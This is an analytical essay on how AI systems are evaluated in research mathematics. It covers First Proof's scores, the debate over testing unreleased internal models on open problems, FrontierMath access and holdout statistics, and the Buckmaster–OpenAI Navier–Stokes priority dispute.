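First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. OpenAI's model went from 5 to 7. But ProofCouncil solved 6 in June, according to the verdicts published then, and 9 in October, which is a gain of three. First Proof has presumably added to ProofCouncil's June score the lattice problem that it lost to server errors, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved.

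These scores are not strictly comparable, because the problems were different and the October proofs could be 50% longer. The grading also differed. In June, referees chose among four grades and the editors decided the verdict, while in October a solution needed a correctness score of at least 0.5. The penalty for wrong answers also matters, because a system that leaves a problem blank may protect its average score but cannot add to its number of correct answers. Siege might have solved more than three problems under the June rules.

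Ten problems is also a very small sample. If we treat each batch as a random sample of problems, the difference between 5 out of 10 and 7 out of 10 is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.21, so luck in the choice of problems could easily account for it. Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's models improved over the summer, but these two scores alone don't show it. Comparisons within a batch are safer, because the same referees graded every system on the same problems.

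Jiang, Zhang and their colleagues, most of them at UCLA, later ran their own harness on the October problems and also counted nine as solved. But their system solved only eight within its time limit, and the ninth after they lifted the limit. They had a language model compare the results with the published answers, which they say was not a review of the proofs. The nine that ProofCouncil solved under First Proof's conditions are therefore much stronger evidence.

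### The systems left out

In June the public-models rule excluded Aletheia, a Google system designed for mathematics, and the full, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Nature). Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who has run informal AI benchmarks, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked First Proof to test the internal models of the three main developers, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

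This objection is reasonable because First Proof's organisers say they want to give the public accurate information about what AI systems can do in mathematical research, as well as advise mathematicians on what to buy. Someone who saw Nature's headline could easily have concluded that the best AI had scored 6 out of 10, even though OpenAI had announced three weeks earlier that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's distance conjecture.

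The rule only partly explains why strong systems were missing. Anthropic and Google could have entered their public models in June, but OpenAI was the only large company that took part. Claude and Gemini appeared only inside the academic teams' harnesses.

The organisers' position is easiest to defend if tests of public models and tests of internal models answer different questions. Mathematicians want to know what they can do with the tools on sale and how much it will cost, while Barreto wants to know how far AI has advanced. Jiang and colleagues argue a related point in their survey of AI and formal mathematics: a benchmark score and a solution to an open problem are different achievements, not successive levels on one scale. Testing Mythos in June would have helped to answer Barreto's question, but mathematicians would not have learned from it what ChatGPT could do for them.

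The wait for a public test can also be short. OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra on 1 August, and First Proof tested the public version two months later. By then OpenAI had a newer internal model, and it published that model's 722 manuscripts the day after First Proof's October tests ended. A test limited to public models will therefore usually lag behind the developers' best work, even if every model is eventually released.

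First Proof could also test internal models and report their scores separately, much as it plans to separate open-weight and closed models in January. However, each extra system can add ten solutions, and each solution needs at least two expert readers. Williams calls grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". Some contributors were also wary of helping AI companies with publicity. Gilbert recalls that they did not want to lend the companies "extra glory" by involving well-known mathematicians. These are good reasons for a small non-profit to spend its referees' time on public models, but they do not establish that other evaluators should leave internal models alone, and First Proof's organisers have not claimed this.

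### Donations and overlapping roles

First Proof takes money from companies whose products it grades. Anthropic and OpenAI both made donations with no conditions attached. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, helped fund the third batch. Other support came from the US defence research agency DARPA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund. Gilbert compares the risk to that of drug companies sponsoring research or designing the trials.

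The organisers have taken several precautions against favouring donors. They spend the companies' donations on preparing problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for the referees, and pay nothing to First Proof's editors or directors. The foundation publishes full reports of its expenses. The referees do not know which system wrote a solution, so they would find it hard to favour a donor. The organisers also turned down the offers to test internal models while they were raising money from the industry, which is some evidence that donors do not dictate the rules.

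The editors do know which system wrote each solution, and in June they made the final decision on every grade. This matters most in close cases. For example, the referees debated whether to ask for major revisions to ProofCouncil's answer to a matroid problem or reject it. Neither grade would have counted as a pass, but a similar dispute over minor revisions could change a system's score. First Proof publishes the referees' reports and the editors' reasoning, so readers can check whether a verdict was fair.

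Srivastava is both one of these editors and a member of AGMAI, and so helps to grade OpenAI's products, advises the company and helps to run a charity it donates to. Both roles are unpaid and public, and there is no sign that either has influenced a verdict. Martin Hairer, who also belongs to AGMAI, wrote First Proof's first batch with ten others.

The overlap may help explain why the two groups value the same kind of openness. AGMAI wants developers to publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result they release, much as First Proof does for its own tests. AGMAI also wants developers that release many results at once to say how many problems of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve. First Proof provides this information by fixing its list of ten problems in advance and reporting every failure.

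## The case for testing internal models

OpenAI answered AGMAI's request to stop in two sentences near the end of a post about its October results. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have answered it. Anyone who wants the full case for testing internal models on hard mathematics must piece it together from what developers have written about testing in general, and from outsiders who have defended the practice or studied how AI companies use unreleased models.

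### Building better models

On 6 October, a week after the request, OpenAI wrote that it was working to release the model behind that day's results. It said this was why it was important "to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics and other sciences". It expects these tests to help it develop tools for those fields faster.

A developer that changes its training data or method has to find out whether the change helped. It can give the old and new versions the same problems, count how many each solves, and look at where they go wrong before deciding what to try next. If both versions solve nearly every problem, the test can't show which is better, so the problems have to get harder as the models improve.

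Developers cannot work out in advance what a new model will be able to do. The Navier–Stokes proof came out only eleven days after training began on the model that found it, and OpenAI says the pace of the model's progress surprised its own mathematicians. Developers therefore need to test a model to find out what it can do.

Tests before release can also change how a developer releases a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, explains that the company's evaluations had put GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards. AGMAI has not asked anyone to stop hacking tests like these. But much of cryptography relies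 on certain mathematical problems being hard, so a developer that never tried its model on advanced mathematics could release a code-breaking tool without knowing it.

This complicates AGMAI's main complaint, that mathematicians cannot use these models, because a developer has to test a model before it can responsibly give them access. Some of those tests may have to involve advanced mathematics. But this argument justifies only as much testing as the developer needs to understand its model, and OpenAI has not explained why that took about 4,000 open problems.

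### Early notice

In its post of 21 September, OpenAI explained why it was sharing the results, but not why it had produced them. The company had been discussing how best to "inform the community of the rapid progress to prepare and adapt the field".

Mathematicians have to make decisions that depend on what AI can do. Someone starting a doctorate now will be looking for a job in several years, and would probably rather learn what an internal model can do today than wait until it goes on sale. Departments have to decide how to judge candidates when a model can produce publishable theorems. Harvard CMSA encourages them to act now on whichever of its suggestions about reviewing and hiring they can already carry out. They can do this without using an internal model, but they need a good idea of what such models can do.

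People who worry about the dangers of AI also use mathematical results as a warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, produced a briefing on OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture in May, the same month OpenAI announced it. The briefing, *Erdos Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), cites the proof alongside measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete and a news report about US plans to police frontier models.

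Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own tests, though not specifically for those in mathematics. According to *Frontier Red Team*, the company's red team tests AI systems to understand "the full extent of their current capabilities" and gives evidence of emerging risks to decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. Such evidence is more useful before a model's release, when the developer can still delay it or add safeguards.

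Early notice is a good reason to publish what a test finds, but it supports practice (a), running problems in private, only if the developer then tells somebody the results. A company could also give notice without solving hundreds of problems, since the disproof of one famous conjecture was enough notice for MIRI.

### Models already in use inside companies

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months of testing and improvement before a possible release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

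During this time an internal model can already affect the outside world, especially if the company uses it to build the next one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the company with the best model can automate more of its own research and so get further ahead of its competitors. They also expect some companies to release less to protect that lead. More and more systems might then stay internal, possibly for as long as anyone uses them. Tests limited to public models would detect the abilities of these systems late or not at all.

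First Proof's first batch gave an early indication of what a test of public models can miss. In the organisers' own trials, the best public models proved only two of the ten statements. The entries that followed revealed what Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* calls "a glaring chasm between public and proprietary efforts".

If developers did what AGMAI asks, they could still use their internal models for programming and AI research, but outsiders would lose one of their few signs of how capable those models are. Mathematical results are an unusually good sign because anyone with the right expertise can check a published proof without using the model that found it, whereas outsiders often have to trust the company about an ordinary benchmark score.

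But a company chooses which proofs to publish, so it could easily hide an ability by withholding them. Legal duties are more dependable because they could inform governments about internal models even if developers stopped announcing proofs. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require frontier developers to report on the risks of internal use, including their safeguards and any remaining risk. Stix and colleagues want developers to go further and tell selected government agencies about a system's capabilities and test results before using it internally.

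### The value of the results

OpenAI also argues that mathematics is a fundamental science whose "novel discoveries may result in a wide range of applications". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, knows of no direct practical uses for the October results but still values them highly. Aaronson has no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in the 372 results, they could use them to do all sorts of new things, some of practical value.

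One result answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, which was roughly whether a quantum computer could perform any operation quickly if it could consult a suitable classical function. Most researchers expected the answer to be no, but the model proved that it is yes. The proof does not provide an efficient way to construct the function, but a surprising result like this can still correct the direction of a field.

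The disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture has been public for longer, so there is more evidence of its value. By 1 August, ten weeks after announcing it, OpenAI could list five papers by other researchers that built on it. In one, Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov used an idea from the AI's disproof to show that another famous conjecture is false for real numbers. That conjecture was, roughly, that a finite set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products.

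Critics of the October release were unimpressed by such benefits. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," wrote AHM. Aaronson replies by imagining Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked for all these bizarre new identities. Aaronson thinks mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, even "a hated corporation". Aaronson also calls the opposite view "totally untenable" because it serves the careers of some mathematicians without any argument that it serves the public, and because nobody could enforce it once anyone with a GPT or Claude subscription has the same abilities.

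These are strong replies to anyone who wants AI companies to leave open problems alone permanently. AGMAI's request is narrower, since it covers only models that outsiders cannot use. A mathematician could agree with Aaronson that problems belong to everyone and still object to a race in which one competitor has a tool that it will not sell to the others. The point about enforcement also slightly supports AGMAI's request, because if the public will soon have the same abilities, waiting for the release means a delay of only a few months.

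Testing an internal model on open problems is therefore useful mostly because it provides solutions earlier. This benefit is small for models that companies release quickly, though not zero, as the five papers in ten weeks suggest. It is much larger for a model that a company never releases.

### What developers did after the request

All three leading developers have continued to publish mathematics from internal models. OpenAI followed part of AGMAI's advice in its October release by reporting how many problems the model had attempted and including Lean proofs for many of the results. AGMAI had also asked for repositories that no AI company controls, but OpenAI used its own GitHub repository while it explored alternatives. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results, although AGMAI had asked for prompts for all of them. OpenAI promised money for workshops and conferences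 to help people understand major AI results, but did not say whether existing non-profits would distribute it.

*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the mathematicians advising OpenAI, presumably AGMAI, as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion". This fits AGMAI's view that a company is still responsible for human understanding after it publishes a proof.

On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more discoveries by an AI model, in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory. OpenAI described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. The experts advised a different release strategy for each discovery.

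AGMAI objected within a day. In a statement quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), it expressed great respect for the scientists but said it wanted understanding to develop in the open, with equal access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version, which it now said was complete, so AGMAI saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". OpenAI had involved mathematicians more closely than in its earlier releases, but this gave some of them a head start over the rest.

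Google has been much quieter. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that Google researchers uploaded six papers, 274 pages in all, to GitHub on 25 November without a press release or blog post. A system of AI agents called Cogentic, running on Gemini 4, had worked from the problem statements alone, with no mathematician involved. One paper gives a method for factoring whole numbers that makes no random choices and provably takes less than exponential time. Publishing this way largely avoids AGMAI's complaint about marketing, but it also does little to warn people.

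A week later, on 2 December, Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory that do come from an internal version of Gemini 4. They concern quadratic fields, which are number systems made by adding the square root of a whole number to the fractions. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but their counterparts in a quadratic field often factor in more than one. A finite object called the class group measures how far a field is from having unique factorization.

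In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted, for every odd prime ℓ, how many elements of a class group have an ℓth power equal to the identity, on average. For fields that come from the square root of a negative number, the predicted average is exactly 2. Davenport and Heilbronn had already proved this for ℓ = 3 in 1971. For ℓ = 5, nobody had shown even that the average stays below some fixed limit. The model proved that it is exactly 2, in a 191-page paper.

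Carlo Pagano, an assistant professor at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, was the only person who worked with the AI agents, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The agents also wrote the main theorems of both papers in Lean, and these passed Lean's proof check. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) points out that DeepMind had not yet released the Lean code, so outsiders could not repeat the check.

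Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported mathematics from an unreleased research version of Claude before the request. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers containing an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack, while the others support the security of some lattice systems.

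### Would solved problems do instead?

A developer can measure a model without using up open problems by giving it solved but unpublished ones, as First Proof does. The model still has to find a real proof, and graders can compare it with a correct solution.

In February OpenAI itself ran an internal model on such problems, all ten in First Proof's first batch. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that they are a better test than contest questions because the model has to build a complete argument in a specialised field, and experts have to review the argument to establish whether it is correct. Both points apply as much to a problem whose proof a mathematician has finished but not published as to an open problem.

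Defenders of open problems can reply that tests with known answers keep getting too easy for leading models. HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* traces this pattern back to Mathematics Dataset, a test that became useless in 2023 once leading models scored above 90%. The same may be happening to First Proof, since the best system solved nine of its ten problems in October.

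This reply is only partly convincing. Researchers released two harder tests in 2021, well before models saturated Mathematics Dataset, and mathematicians can make First Proof's problems harder too. GPT-6 Astra without a harness still failed on three of its existing problems, which leaves some room to measure better models.

A more serious difficulty is the small number of problems. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of its model solves 60% of research problems where the old one solved 50%. If it tests each version on a separate random sample, it needs about 200 problems per version before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Using the same problems for both versions would usually reduce that number, but First Proof's first three batches contained only 30 problems in total, far fewer than the number of open problems.

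However, a company the size of OpenAI could pay for more. It commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, and it could commission unpublished proofs from mathematicians in the same way. Each problem would cost more, since a research result takes weeks or months to find, but most contributors would have done the research anyway. Grading need not cost more than for open problems, which have no known solution to compare with the model's.

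Open problems are hardest to replace in tests of what the strongest models can do. First Proof's human proofs in October could be no longer than 12 pages, and mathematicians seldom have an unpublished proof of a famous conjecture. No test based on short, unpublished human proofs could have shown that a model was able to write DeepMind's 191-page paper. A developer that wants to know the limits of its best model will eventually have to test it on problems nobody has solved. It could use a few open problems for this and solved ones for routine comparisons between versions.

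### Is notice useful without access?

Naming a solved problem can be useful even before anyone sees the proof. OpenAI's post of 21 September did not list the solved problems, so it was little help to anyone planning their own research.

For example, OpenAI announced on 26 October that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Many theorems in computer science assume the hypothesis or a stronger version of it. In one of the five papers that followed the disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture, Saha, Xu and Ye assumed the stronger version to show that a certain geometric problem cannot be solved quickly. The stronger version implies the original, so if the original is false, we can no longer conclude anything about that problem from their theorem. Researchers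 can reconsider such theorems without using OpenAI's model.

Governments and people who maintain security systems can also act without access to the internal model. A cryptographer can read a description of a new attack found by a model and work out which systems it threatens, and a regulator can demand a risk report.

Mathematicians who want to understand a proof have a harder time, but public models can help. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. OpenAI's internal model proved it. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". She asked Astra, a public model, to assemble some of the main claims from different parts of the text, and it was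 good enough to do so.

But an announcement does not let mathematicians try the internal model on their own problems, and Astra is no substitute if the internal model is much stronger. Someone competing with the company to solve a problem may gain nothing from early notice except learning sooner that they have lost. OpenAI wrote in August that "ensuring widespread access is fundamental" to supporting scientists and mathematicians, which is close to AGMAI's position.

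## Does a developer's access to the problems spoil the score?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and answers, which no other developer had. In December 2024 it announced a record score on the benchmark. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained a model on the problems, but a developer can get a misleadingly high score on problems it has seen even if it never trains on them. Epoch AI adopted a holdout set as a safeguard, but the set is so small that it can detect only a large effect.

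### The terms of the commission

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from January 2025, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. Google DeepMind and Anthropic therefore could not get the same access unless OpenAI agreed.

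Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before launching FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI did not agree until shortly before it announced its new model, o3, on 20 December. A new version of the FrontierMath paper that day included an acknowledgement of OpenAI's "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The acknowledgement did not mention ownership or access, which Epoch AI explained a month later, after one of its contractors complained online.

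Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know any of this. Epoch AI's agreement allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI accepts that it should have done so systematically. Some might have refused to contribute if they had known. This complaint is about how Epoch AI treated its contributors, and it would stand even if the access had not affected any score.

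Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI, apologised and said that Epoch had "a verbal agreement" with OpenAI not to use the material in training. In Meyer (2025), *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, asks how far OpenAI had trained "directly or indirectly" on the problems, for example by generating variations on them. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when the article appeared. But Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". The denial covers more than training, but outsiders cannot check it.

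Some people thought the suspicion was excessive. Rute (2025), an AI researcher who acknowledged a conflict of interest, pointed out on a forum for Lean users that people had for years loosely trusted OpenAI and Google when they said they tried not to train directly on other mathematics tests. This is a fair point about OpenAI's honesty. But most of those tests were public, so every developer had the same chance to misuse them, whereas only OpenAI had that chance with FrontierMath.

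### What OpenAI could see of the holdout set

In January 2025 Besiroglu wrote as if Epoch AI already had a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen, but Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, wrote that they were still developing it. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the new set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* dates the completed collection of 300 problems to 28 February 2025. That was ten weeks after the o3 announcement, so the holdout set could not have protected the disputed score.

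OpenAI also has the problem statements in the finished set, but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer calls this an illusion of a holdout set, because a company that has the questions can pay other mathematicians to answer them.

Romer is right that OpenAI could do this, and for a company that had already commissioned 300 problems, the cost of 50 more solutions would be small. But OpenAI would have to set out to cheat. Engineers who have both the questions and the answers can misuse them without intending to cheat, by running the test whenever they want to know whether a change has helped. Withholding the solutions makes that harder, because the engineers cannot score the model's answers. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. Epoch AI published an independent assessment three months later, though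 it tested the released model, not the December one.

Epoch AI drew the 50 held-out problems at random, but only from the last problems it added, according to the conflict-of-interest statement by Besiroglu and colleagues. The collection had 180 problems in late November, so the draw covered at most 120 of the 300. If the later problems were harder or easier than the earlier ones, that would also make a model score differently on the held-out problems, regardless of the developer's access.

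OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, which followed in the summer of 2025, on different terms. For 20 of these problems Epoch AI withholds the statements as well as the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these figures for the problems that are not public:

| | Problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
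| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Even the Tier 4 holdout has a limit, because Epoch AI has to send the questions to a model to get answers. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes entering the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, so OpenAI's servers received every problem statement, including those OpenAI was not supposed to have. Whether that matters depends on what the company stores and who looks at it.

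### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. On 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch AI published its own test of the version OpenAI had just released, which scored about 10%.

Some of the difference was visible from the start. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it did a great deal of computation on each question. OpenAI had also published a lower score for o3 that day, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the lower score matched Epoch AI's result.

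The model had changed too. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a different benchmark, had tested o3 before its release. It said in *Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks* that the public o3 was "a different model" and that every released setting used less computing power than the version it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

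Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's December test, suggested three possible causes of the drop: a more powerful harness, more computation, and a different selection of problems. OpenAI had used the 180 problems available in November, whereas Epoch AI used the 290 non-public ones from February. The change of problems cannot explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all 180 and the December model had failed the other 110, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 16%.

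None of these explanations involves OpenAI's access to the problems, and the drop from 25% to 10% is poor evidence that access mattered. OpenAI also had the solutions to more than 80% of the problems in Epoch AI's test, so a move from familiar to unfamiliar problems does not explain o3's lower score. The December score is evidence against the crudest kind of cheating, because OpenAI had the answers to all 180 problems and a model that had memorised them would have got far more than a quarter right.

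The same thing happened with a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32% with tool use, while Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

### How access can raise a score without training

Developers compare many versions of a model before they release one. Suppose a developer runs each version on the same problems, keeps the one with the highest score and publishes that score. Even if no version has trained on the problems, the published score will probably be too high.

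This happens because every score is partly luck. A model that can solve 30% of problems of a certain kind will average 15 right out of 50, but it may get 12 one time and 18 another. The version with the highest score is probably good, but it was probably also lucky, and the luck will not carry over to new problems.

We can estimate the size of the effect. If a model's true skill, the share of all such problems it would solve, is p, then its score on n randomly chosen problems has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true skill of 30% and 50 problems, this is 6.5 percentage points. If 20 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of their scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true skill. The developer would therefore publish, on average, a score of about 42%, which is 12 points too high. With 300 problems, the standard error is 2.6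 points, and the published score would be only about 5 points too high.

Versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so their errors are not independent. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives some idea of the size of this overlap. Epoch AI made 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 problems. A single run solved 85 problems, and two runs solved 101 between them. If each run had solved a random 29% of the problems, two runs would have solved about 145.

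This overlap makes the effect smaller. If a model solves a given problem with probability q, the chance that it fails the first time and succeeds the second is q(1 − q). The second run added 16 problems, or 5.5% of the set, so q(1 − q) averaged 0.055. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, the average would have been about 0.21. The standard error is proportional to the square root of this average, so scores vary by luck only about half as much as in the simple calculation. The best of 20 runs would then be about 6 points too high with 50 problems and 2.5 points too high with 300. Different versions of a model probably overlap less in the problems they solve than repeated runs of one version do, so the true figures should lie between the two estimates.

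The versions probably also differ in skill, since otherwise the developer would have no reason to compare them. If their true skill varies as much as their luck, the top score among 20 versions on a 50-problem test will be about 9 points too high instead of 12. The version with that score will also be about 9 points better than the average version, so it makes sense to choose it, but publishing the score used to choose it is a mistake.

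These calculations also limit how much suspicion of o3 is reasonable. On 180 problems, picking the luckiest of 20 versions could lift a model with a true skill of about 20% to a score of 25%, but not a model with a true skill of 2%. Even if OpenAI had chosen o3 this way, which McAleese denied, most of the improvement over earlier models would have been real. OpenAI also had little time, since the earliest version of the benchmark dates from 22 October 2024 and the 180-problem set was only 24 days old when OpenAI announced the score.

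Access can help in other ways that are harder to measure. A developer can use the problems to compare harnesses or instructions as easily as versions of the model. With only the problem statements, it can also see which fields come up often and buy training material in them. The model may then become truly better at the kind of problem in the test without improving as much in the rest of mathematics.

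### Comparing seen and held-out problems

A holdout set should expose a score raised in this way, but 50 problems are too few. If a model with a true skill of 30% attempts 250 seen problems and 50 held-out ones, and access gives it no advantage, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of √(0.21/250 + 0.21/50), or 7.1 points. In 95% of such tests, the two scores would fall within 14 points of each other by luck alone. Choosing the best of 20 versions on the 250 seen problems would inflate the score by about 5 points, and the comparison would detect a gap of that size only about one time in ten. To reduce the margin from 14 points to 5, Epoch AI would need about 650 problems in each group.

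The comparison is much better for detecting memorisation. A model that had learned most of the answers might score 90% on seen problems and 30% on held-out ones, and 50 held-out problems are plenty to reveal a gap that large.

Epoch AI has published comparisons for several OpenAI models. The figures for GPT-5 Pro, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, count a problem as solved if the model got it right in at least one of two runs:

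| Model | Problems | Solved, seen by OpenAI | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

None of these results suggests that OpenAI's models had memorised the answers. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI notes that the difference is not statistically significant, but the margin of error is about 15 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no advantage to one of 25 points.

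On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never received from Epoch AI. After testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI reported "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that OpenAI had fitted the model to the problems it knew. But access should not make a model worse, so something else must explain why GPT-5.2 Pro did so much better on the held-out problems. If its 15 correct answers had fallen at random among the 48 problems, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 3% of the time. The held-out problems are probably easier. The other two models add little evidence for this, since OpenAI's models tend to solve the same problems.

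If the held-out problems are easier, the comparison could hide a real advantage. Suppose they are easy enough to raise any model's score by 40 points, and access raises OpenAI's score on the other problems by 10. OpenAI's model would still score 30 points higher on the held-out problems, as GPT-5.4 Pro did. Testing another developer's model, such as Claude, would help separate the two effects. If Claude also scored 30 points higher, access probably gave OpenAI little advantage. If Claude scored 40 points higher, access might explain the 10-point difference between the models. With only 48 problems, even this comparison would detect only a large advantage.

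Access to the problems can explain less of the recent scores on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems after the corrections of June 2026, two of them public. The 98% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra corresponds to 40 of the other 41. Epoch AI removed seven problems in that revision. Even if all seven came from the holdout set, at least 13 held-out problems remained, and Astra missed at most one of them. Whatever OpenAI gained from access to the other problems, its model could evidently solve problems of this kind without it.

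Other developers have also done well without access to the problems. When Epoch AI tested Google's AI co-mathematician on Tier 4, Epoch's staff typed in the problems themselves and Google's developers never saw them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48, a record at the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 88% on the revised Tier 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. But these results don't show how GPT-5.5 would have done if OpenAI had never seen the problems.

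### Open problems and the Buckmaster dispute

Epoch AI paid for its later collection of open problems with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, so no AI company owns them. But it sells access to the programs that check proposed answers, and OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026, according to a wiki entry on FrontierMath. A developer can use such a program to compare versions of its model privately, much as it could with a list of answers.

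An open problem can also have a partial solution that only a few people know about. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not heard of. That preprint was public, but the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof concerns work that was not.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They made heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises and quotes the statement Buckmaster published on 8 September, the day OpenAI released its proof.

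By Buckmaster's account, the two had a breakthrough on 15 August. They later heard of a rumour at OpenAI that Anthropic had solved "a major open problem". They contacted OpenAI and learned that it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach. Buckmaster asked when the team had sent its first prompt. OpenAI did not answer directly for some time, but eventually agreed that the team had sent it in the past few days, after information about their work had reached the company.

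Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on or had access to their Codex sessions, which contained all the project's drafts. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster asked again about training and says he got no answer. OpenAI offered to wait for him to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

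OpenAI, however, says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It says the rumours and a sudden improvement in its internal model prompted it to try the model on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and that its agents had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem by 5 September, after about 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having seen Buckmaster's work and says his Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

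The two accounts agree that OpenAI began after hearing rumours. The rumours alone were useful, because a company is more likely to spend a lot of computing power on a famous problem if it believes that someone has just solved one. OpenAI says that it did not learn from them how to solve anything and that it tried all the open Millennium problems, so it may not have known which to choose. If its staff had also heard which method Buckmaster and Alpöge were using, that would have helped much more. The similarity of the approaches might suggest that they had, but specialists who know the same literature often try the same method.

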